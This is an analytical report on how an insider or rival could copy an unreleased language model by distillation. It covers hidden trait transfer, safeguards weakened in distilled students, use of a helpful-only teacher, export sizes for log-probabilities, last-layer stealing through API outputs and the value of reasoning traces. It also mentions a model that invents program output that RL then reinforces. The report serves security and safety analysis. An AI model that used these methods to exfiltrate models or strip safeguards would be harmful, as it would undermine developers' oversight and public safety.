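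Their explanation is that if two models begin with identical weights, training one to imitate the other's output on almost any subject tends to move its weights in the direction the other's have already moved, so it also picks up the other's trait. Later work, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens.

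A shared base is not always necessary for transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small models and found some transfer in every combination, including models of different size and design, though it was usually far weaker when the models didn't match. Among students whose preference for the animal rose above that of every comparison student, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, 0.8 points when they had the same design but differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, and 2.5 points when they had different designs. A few mismatched pairs showed much larger effects, often after training so long that it damaged the student's general command of language. *Subliminal Learning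 Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between the larger OLMo and Qwen models.

Hidden transfer can extend beyond preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function, and the student trained only on the teacher's unrelated text. The student scored 0.38, the teacher 0.92 and a straight-line formula 0.27, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But the student learned little from sampled text alone, and the effect was substantial only when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens.

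A rival developer would normally train its own base model, and that model should learn mostly what the stolen answers visibly contain. Hidden transfer is more likely if the buyer builds on open weights from the developer whose model produced the answers, or if an insider passes the answers to someone who already has a related model.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

Developers often warn that copied models are dangerous because they lose the original's safeguards. Anthropic writes that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but it reports no tests of copied models.

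A copy trained only on a model's answers does not get the classifiers that screen the model's exchanges, because those safeguards are separate from the model. It could in principle learn to refuse requests, though, because refusals are part of the model's own behaviour.

Jahan and Sun's $12 medical copy gave unsafe replies to 86% of the 50 harmful medical requests they wrote, compared with 46% for LLaMA-3 8B before training. The training data contained only harmless questions. But the teacher gave unsafe replies to 66% of the requests, so it had few safeguards to pass on, and each request counts for two percentage points. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on harmless medical text from another source, so it cannot show whether copying caused the increase.

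In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained students from three model families on 15,000 harmless instructions. One version learned only from the data set's reference answers, which is ordinary fine-tuning. The other also learned from a larger model's token probabilities. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on the test where distillation raised that rate most.

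| Student | Test | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals as much as distillation did, which suggests that any further training weakens them. Only the Llama student's refusals weakened clearly more under distillation. The results also depended on the test and the formatting. On another test, AdvBench, compliance stayed below 6% for every student. When Budathoki and colleagues left out the special markers that set off each turn of a conversation, the distilled Gemma student complied with 19.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 51.4%.

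Including refusals in the training data does not reliably prevent the loss. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful or borderline prompts in ten languages, then trained three student models on those responses to make the students safer. On a separate test, Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. The change for Llama-3-8B was too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of o1-mini's responses were careful discussions of sensitive subjects rather than plain refusals, and removing them reduced or reversed the harm. All three students also became worse at mathematics.

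Safeguards can also pass to a student. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text when trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because the models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Those students started from LLaMA models without safety training, whereas the students in the 2026 experiments had already learned to refuse requests, and the new training disrupted that behavior.

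All of these students had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the teachers were small too. Nobody has published a comparable test of a large commercial model that its maker trained partly on a rival's answers. Such a maker would normally add its own safety training, which would affect the final model's behaviour more than the copied text would.

An insider could increase the risk by choosing a helpful-only model as the teacher. A student trained on that model's responses to harmful prompts would learn to comply directly, and even innocuous text from the model may carry some risk. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher with weakened safeguards can weaken a student's safeguards through harmless-looking data, and advises particular caution when the two models share a base architecture.

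## What log-probabilities add

An insider who exports a model's log-probabilities along with its text gives the student model more to learn from at each token position, but must smuggle out a much larger file.

### One token or the whole distribution

Suppose a text begins "She poured the tea into a" and the vocabulary has only five words. The table gives invented probabilities for the next word. Training changes the student's score for each word in proportion to a target minus the student's current probability. If the student has only the text, the target is 1 for the word the teacher happened to write, here "mug", and 0 for every other word. If the student has the full distribution, the targets are the teacher's probabilities.

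| Next word | Teacher | Student | Adjustment from the text alone | Adjustment from the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.05 |
| glass | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| bowl | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| shoe | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

Training on the text alone makes "cup" less likely, even though it is the teacher's first choice. It also lowers "bowl" and "shoe" by the same amount, although the teacher gives "bowl" four times the probability of "shoe".

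These errors average out over many samples. If the teacher completed the sentence a thousand times, it would write "cup" about 600 times, and the average adjustment would be close to the last column. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that sampled text leads to the same objective as the full distribution. Probabilities therefore mainly reduce the amount of data the student needs. The reduction can be large, because a long passage almost never recurs word for word, so the student usually sees only one sample at each position.

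### Soft targets and temperature

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean called the teacher's probabilities soft targets. In their example, an image classifier given a photo of a BMW may assign "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than the probability it assigns "carrot". Such ratios contain information about which things resemble each other, and a single correct label omits that information.

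To make small probabilities count for more, Hinton and colleagues used a temperature. A model first computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each token i, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities in the table become 0.41, 0.26, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.05, so "shoe" is about five times as likely as it was at T = 1.

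The distillation loss at one position is

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, both at temperature T. Hinton and colleagues got their best results by adding a small share of the ordinary loss on the correct answer. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments from the soft targets by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying by T² keeps the two parts in proportion.

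Minimising this loss also minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The last term depends only on the teacher, so training the student cannot change it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is 0.24 for the teacher and student in the table at T = 1.

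In an early experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on about 2,000 hours of English, and it classified 58.9% of short slices of test audio correctly. The same design reached 44.5% when trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels, and 57.0% when trained on 3% of the data with soft targets from a model trained on all the data.

In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train a student. After they corrected the student's tendency to under-predict that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had presumably learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" when shown other digits. Soft targets can fill some gaps in a training set, which matters to an insider who has too few questions to put to the model. But one missing digit out of ten is a much smaller gap than a missing subject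 in a language model's training data.

### How much language models gain

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when soft targets help in pre-training. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. A temperature of 1 produced the best students, so the flattening that Hinton and colleagues used did not help here. In simplified form, their fitted law is

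L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on ordinary text, N is the student's size and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. The factor g rises as the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second. Past some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. This may help explain Lambert's report that the strongest models are often hard to use as teachers, and it could make an unreleased model's outputs less valuable to a buyer whose student is much weaker.

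Distillation beat ordinary training on the same text only when the student's data or computing budget was below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and only when the teacher already existed or had another use. With enough data, ordinary training always caught up.

An insider's buyer meets the second condition because the developer has already paid for the teacher. Whether the buyer meets the first depends on how much data and computing power it has, and a buyer short of either has more to gain. The comparison is less informative about difficult questions, because without the teacher the buyer may have no good answers to train on.

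In these experiments, the teacher model processed existing text and returned a probability distribution at each position, without generating any text. A developer that looks for extraction by counting generated tokens would also need to count returned probabilities.

### Storing the probabilities

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, one full distribution takes up 400 KB. Full distributions for the 4-billion-token data set from the earlier example would take up 1.6 petabytes, 100,000 times as much as its text, so stealing the weights would be far easier.

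Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with three bytes for each token's ID and two for its probability, reduces the total to 400 GB. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) tested such shortened lists by training 300-million-parameter students on web text with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Full distributions lowered the student's loss from 2.81 to 2.75, and the table shows how much of that gain each shortened version kept.

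| Stored at each position | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| 12 most likely tokens | −99% |
| 25 most likely tokens | −21% |
| 50 most likely tokens | 5% |
| 100 most likely tokens | 55% |
| 20 most likely, with the remaining probability assigned to the actual next token | 73% |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random | About 100% |

Short lists of top tokens did more harm than good because they distort the probabilities the student learns to match. If the tea example keeps only "cup" and "mug", the student learns to give them 0.71 and 0.29 and to treat everything else as impossible. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to the teacher's probabilities avoids this, because rare words then appear, on average, as often as the teacher would produce them.

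The benefit also appeared with a larger pair of models. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 57.5 on a set of language tests when it learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher by the random method, and 55.6 without distillation. After further training to follow instructions, the scores were 59.4 and 54.5. Anshumann and colleagues tested no student above 3 billion parameters.

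Their random samples take three bytes per token because they need less precision. The next table compares the possible exports under the 10 GB daily egress limit assumed earlier. The sizes for probabilities exclude the accompanying text.

| Export | Size | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 4 billion tokens | 16 GB | 38 hours |
| 12 random tokens per position | 144 GB | 14 days |
| 20 most likely tokens per position | 400 GB | 40 days |
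| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | 100 days |
| Full distributions | 1.6 PB | 438 years |

Probabilities therefore lack much of the advantage that text has over weights. An egress limit that barely slows text would delay even the shortened lists of probabilities by weeks if they have to cross the boundary it protects.

Two further problems reduce the value of log-probabilities to a buyer. The distillation loss compares teacher and student token by token, so both models must divide text into the same tokens. A rival whose model uses a different vocabulary would have to convert the probabilities, probably losing some information, or use only the text. Log-probabilities also help less when the text is unlike the teacher's training data. When Anshumann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher on such text, the student's average test score rose only from 40.1 to 40.2.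 After they trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of similar text, the student reached 41.1. Someone who can only query a model cannot retrain it this way, although the problem should be smaller for answers the teacher wrote itself.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model trained on a fixed file of teacher outputs learns from situations that arose in the teacher's text. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on text it generates itself. The teacher model computes a log-probability for each token in that text, and the training program uses these values as grades, making tokens with poor grades less likely.

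Thinking Machines Lab measures the difference with the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = average of [log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)]

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the student's log-probability minus the teacher's is 3.9, a heavy penalty. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the difference is −0.18, a slight reward. Reinforcement learning on a maths problem often provides only one grade for the whole attempt. This method grades every token, so it can locate the step where the attempt went wrong.

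The company tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model. Fine-tuning on answers to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 training steps, using some 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used 9 times less computation than fine-tuning alone would have if the fine-tuning answers already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to generate them.

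The Qwen3 Technical Report had earlier compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on the same test after 17,920 hours of processor time, and distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines Lab improved a model by reinforcement learning, then distilled the improved model back into the original. Distillation reached the same level with 50 to 100 times less computation.

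The method also needs few questions. Training on a single maths prompt, with 5,120 graded attempts, brought the student close to its teacher's score. The shortage of questions that makes a large text data set hard to collect would therefore matter less.

These are favourable cases, because teacher and student came from the same family. The figure of 2 million prompts is also an extrapolation, and the teacher in the main experiment was no larger than the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that the method works only if the two models have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher offers abilities the student has not encountered in training. An unreleased model would probably offer such abilities to most buyers, but a rival's student might not reason in a compatible way.

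As with any live grading, the main obstacle for an insider is that the teacher must remain available throughout training. Each training step changes the student's weights and therefore its next attempts, so the insider can't collect the grades in advance, even though they are only one number per token. If the developer closes the account halfway through, the grading stops, whereas a stolen file would still be useful.

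### What outputs disclose about the model itself

Log-probabilities also contain information about the model's design. Just before choosing a token, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is its hidden width. The final layer is a matrix W with one row for each vocabulary entry. Multiplying W by the list g gives the logits:

z = W g

A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden width, so the logits cannot all vary independently. Llama models released in 2023, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192. The invented model below has a vocabulary of five words and a width of two.

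| Word | Row of W | Prompt A, g = (2, 1) | Prompt B, g = (1, 3) | Prompt C, g = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| mug | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| glass | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| bowl | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| shoe | (−1, −1) | −3 | −4 | −2 |

Each prompt produces five logits, but the column for C is exactly twice the column for A minus the column for B. The column for any other prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B. All the outputs therefore lie on a plane in five-dimensional space, whose two dimensions match the hidden width. Someone who saw only the outputs could find the width by counting the linearly independent columns.

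The same reasoning applies to log-probabilities, which are the logits minus one constant per prompt. Subtracting each column's average removes that constant, and the resulting columns still span at most two dimensions. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves this for models of any size.

Enough outputs also determine W itself, though only up to a change of coordinates. If G is any invertible matrix, then

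W g = (W G)(G⁻¹ g)

so a model with final layer WG and correspondingly altered hidden numbers produces identical outputs. Many models scale the hidden numbers to a fixed length before the final layer, and this narrows the ambiguity to a rotation. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains why outputs alone cannot remove the rotation.

In March 2024, two teams showed that this worked on commercial models whose interfaces returned only a few log-probabilities at a time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered, with OpenAI's permission, the final layers of its small models ada (width 1,024) for $4 and babbage (width 2,048) for $12. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the team not to publish them. The team estimated that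 extracting the final layers of the two versions would cost roughly $2,000 and $8,000, and did not extract them.

Finlayson and colleagues studied gpt-3.5-turbo independently for under $1,000. They estimated a width of 4,600 to 4,650, but suspected that faulty outputs had inflated the result and settled on 4,096 because developers often choose powers of two. From this they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time. Both inferences rely on other developers' habits, so the parameter count is much less certain than the widths OpenAI confirmed.

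OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them of the weakness, which came largely from combining log-probabilities with an option that let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues suggested removing that option, blocking its use with log-probabilities, or adding noise to the outputs. Khilar's tests on a small artificial model suggest that noise protects the final layer better than the width. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the recovered width was still correct at the highest noise level tested.

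This gives an attacker limited information. In the largest Llama model that Carlini and colleagues tested, the final layer holds about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to deeper layers. Khilar argues that the obstacle is fundamental, because many different inner layers can produce the same outputs. In one artificial example, 87.5% of the parameters in an inner matrix could change without affecting any output. An insider may also be able to look up the width in internal documents, so the result matters more for outsiders.

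The same property could help an investigator. Finlayson and colleagues found that a complete set of logits can identify the model that produced it, even among checkpoints from the same training run. A developer that recovered stolen outputs with full probability distributions could therefore check whether one of its unreleased models produced them. It is less clear whether a shortened list of probabilities would be enough.

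### What interfaces return now

Public access to log-probabilities has narrowed for reasoning models. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the supported options differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that a request for the 20 most likely tokens worked with an older model, gpt-4.1-nano.

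In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for log-probabilities made through an interface designed to match OpenAI's. A reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them, but the exchange does not show what Google's own interface returned. These threads predate GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, so they do not establish what those models return.

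Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every probability, so a rival can already use Kimi K3.1 Pro as a teacher for all the methods above.

Developers' training methods offer some clues to what their internal interfaces return. Reinforcement learning software commonly records the log-probability of each token a model writes, because the training formula uses it. A company that uses on-policy distillation on its own models also needs a service that scores text from another model. Some engineers at such companies must therefore have access to log-probabilities. Most other staff don't need them, so a developer could probably withhold them from ordinary accounts without disrupting much work.

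## What reasoning traces add and what they reveal about training

Reasoning traces avoid the main practical problems of log-probabilities. They are ordinary text, so they take up little space, and a student model with a different vocabulary can learn from them. They also contain working that the finished answer leaves out. The table shows three invented outputs for the question "Is 221 prime?"

| Output | Text |
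|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 3? The digits add up to 5, so no. 5? It ends in 1, so no. 7 × 31 = 217, no. 11 × 20 = 220, no. 13 × 17 = 130 + 91 = 221, yes. Check: 221 ÷ 17 = 13. Not prime. |
| Reasoning summary | Tested small prime numbers in turn and found a factor. |
| Answer | No, 221 = 13 × 17. |

Training on the trace gives a student model examples of how to try a factor, reject it, move to the next and check the result, whereas training on the answer alone gives it only "13" to predict. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes traces as a prime target for copiers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that they can also reveal information withheld from the final answer.

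### The results that set expectations in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 samples that R1 had generated, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, they trained the base version of one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

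| Test | 32B model, reinforcement learning only | 32B model, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The 32B model scored 25.6 points higher on AIME 2024 when fine-tuned on R1's outputs than when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning needs far less computing power. Even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning.

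Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *s1* that far fewer traces could be enough. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They discarded questions that either Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they planned to train, or a smaller Qwen model could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, up from 8. When the team also made it keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped, it solved 17, one fewer than Gemini.

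Muennighoff and colleagues compared their model with others of the same size.

| 32B model | Source of the traces | Number of samples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | None | 26.7% |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's student | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |

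The source and choice of traces mattered at least as much as their number. Training on all 59,000 traces brought no substantial gain over training on the chosen 1,000, while models trained on 1,000 traces picked at random, or only for length or variety, scored about 30% worse on AIME on average. *LIMO* (2025) similarly reported 57.1% on AIME after training on 817 samples.

So few examples can hardly teach a model mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result as a sign that reasoning ability is already latent in a model after pre-training. *LIMO* makes the same argument, provided the model already knows enough about the subject. The s1 data supports this view, since an automated grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. The student model seems to have learned mainly how to work through a problem, which it could learn even from a solution that reached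 the wrong answer.

A data set of this size would be easy to generate and copy out. R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of problems from 2024 competitions. A thousand traces of that length come to 8.8 million tokens, or about 35 MB of text. A single stream at the speeds measured in the TraceLab data would generate them in two to three days. Because 8.8 million tokens is only about twice what the average developer in that data produced in eight months, counting output tokens might not single out the account. But the large gain from 1,000 traces was in a student model that had not yet learned to reason at length. The best open-weight models of late 2026 already do so, and a buyer starting from one of them should expect much less from a set this small.

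### Traces as a starting point for reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's comparison now looks less favourable to copying because reinforcement learning has improved. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek's 32B student against DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which another team had trained from the same base model with a newer form of reinforcement learning. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests and the student averaged 91.4%. The DAPO model scored higher on all three, although the tests are easier than AIME and both models were close to the maximum.

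The team also trained eight smaller base models with each method, using the same questions. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for seven of them. They also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning on the five models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the combination beat either method alone for all five. It beat reinforcement learning alone by 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen models, and by more than 6 points for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2B.

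The way reinforcement learning assigns credit helps explain why the combination works. In DeepSeek's method, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the reward for one attempt, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its A is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26, so training strongly favours whatever the successful attempt did. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no training signal.

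If a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 is 0.16%. If fine-tuning on traces raises the success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 56%. The traces only have to make the student succeed occasionally, because reinforcement learning can then raise the success rate further. In Javaheri and colleagues' own models, distillation increased the share of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the solutions more reliable.

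A buyer that can run large-scale reinforcement learning would therefore want traces mainly for tasks its own model almost never completes. A buyer without the computing power for this would depend more on the traces and probably end up with a weaker model.

### OpenAI's comparison of summaries and full traces

Several developers give customers summaries instead of reasoning traces, so an insider's advantage depends on how much more a student model learns from the full traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) presents an experiment on this question, and a Japanese news article in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), reports the experiment's design and scores.

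An Astra-class model, from OpenAI's most capable line, worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained one copy of a student model on the reasoning summaries that customers see and another copy on the full traces. Both copies then received light reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another test of security skills. The scores below are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 weighted output tokens.

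| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces outscored the student trained on summaries in every row. Reinforcement learning widened the gap on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 points and narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8. It also raised both students' scores by more than training on full traces instead of summaries did. The student trained on summaries scored well above the other student once it had reinforcement learning and the other did not.

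With less room to reason, students trained on summaries could instead outperform those trained on full traces. At a budget of about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6% for the one trained on full traces. A plausible reason is that full traces teach a student to reason at length, so a tight limit cuts it off before it finishes, while summaries teach a more compact style.

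OpenAI concluded that large numbers of full traces can teach skills that go beyond the original work, even when that work was authorised. The teacher's tasks were programming and defence, but ExploitBench measures a skill that attackers use. Traces from a developer's routine internal security work could therefore be as sensitive as traces from tests of dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that hidden traces are worth protecting. The result also comes from one student model and one training procedure, though the company plans to test others. O'Shei (2026) notes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the reinforcement learning was light. A serious competitor would do much more of it. The figures compare traces with summaries and do not measure how much either adds to reinforcement learning alone.

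### When summaries are almost as good

Two months earlier, Javaheri and colleagues had reached a different result. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 8,000 mathematics questions answered by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version learned from the teacher's full working, and the other from expanded summaries, which are longer solutions that a small, weak model wrote from the summaries. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, and the team repeated the sequence with harder questions.

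| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces, one round | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries, one round | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, two rounds | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Expanded summaries, two rounds | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on full traces outperformed the student trained on expanded summaries on all three tests. After one round, the two were about level on the harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH-500. On GSM8K, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than one trained with reinforcement learning alone, but it made up the difference in the second round. The gain on the harder tests could not have come from the weak model that expanded the summaries, because training on solutions that model wrote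 without the summaries brought no benefit on those tests.

The team found much the same with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose hidden traces it had also obtained. Students trained on expanded summaries from Gemini Flash 3.6 improved too, but the team had no full Gemini traces for comparison.

Differences in what the students received explain part of the disagreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's student learned from summaries as customers see them. When Javaheri and colleagues trained on unexpanded summaries from the open teacher, the gain vanished after reinforcement learning, leaving the student no better than one that had skipped distillation. Full traces therefore beat plain summaries in both experiments. OpenAI's result may overstate how well summaries protect against a copier who processes them further.

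The tasks also differed greatly in length. The median trace that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the mathematics questions had 175 reasoning tokens, so a summary would leave out little. OpenAI's student models could use up to about 520,000 tokens on a security task. A summary of that much work would have to omit most of the failed attempts and small decisions, and a weak model could hardly reconstruct them.

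Javaheri and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, so their students could not benefit from learning to reason at length. In one of their side experiments, a Qwen2.5-7B student scored 64.2% on MATH-500 before training, 75.4% after training on the usual teacher's solutions, and 38.2% after training on Qwen3-14B's solutions instead. Qwen3-14B normally reasons at length, and the limit may have cut off its student's responses. This fits the reversal OpenAI saw at its small budget.

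The size of the student probably matters too. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 28.8% over the three tests with GPT-5 mini's full traces, 29.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and 30.5% with the much weaker Qwen teacher. A student that gains nothing from a far better teacher is unlikely to show the difference between that teacher's traces and a rough reconstruction. After the second round of training, full traces were about 2 points ahead on the harder tests, which may be an early sign that the difference grows as the student improves.

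If these explanations are right, full traces are most valuable to developers with a large student model, long tasks and plenty of computing power for reasoning, and these are also the most likely buyers of an insider's files. Training a large student on expanded summaries of long agentic tasks would settle the matter. Hiding full traces from most staff would reduce what an insider could extract through an account, perhaps by a lot for long tasks, but the insider could still collect an unreleased model's answers and summaries, which outsiders can't get.

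### Inferring the training from habits of reasoning

Traces might also help a competitor work out how the developer trained the model, which could be more useful in the long run than a single copy. This is difficult because different training methods can produce similar text.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, shows how reinforcement learning can shape a trace. Guo and colleagues trained it without example solutions, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew much longer. It began to check its results and try alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one trace, it squared both sides of an equation, began to rearrange the result, then stopped and reviewed the problem from the start.

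Such habits in another model's traces are evidence that reinforcement learning took place somewhere, though possibly in a different company's model. The s1 model learned to reason at length from 1,000 examples without any reinforcement learning, so the habits alone don't show that a model's developer used it.

Oddities in the text can give more specific clues. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a trace, which Guo and colleagues attribute to a base model trained mostly on those two languages. Someone reading these traces could have guessed the main languages of the training data. For R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. The language in R1's traces is consistent, and a reader would see no sign of the reward or the drop in performance.

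Javaheri and colleagues found another habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often answers mathematics questions by writing a Python program and then making up its output. They compared versions of the model and established that the base model already had this habit and that reinforcement learning strengthened it, because the made-up output was often correct. Fine-tuning on another model's traces removed the habit. The finished model's text alone would not have shown when in training it arose.

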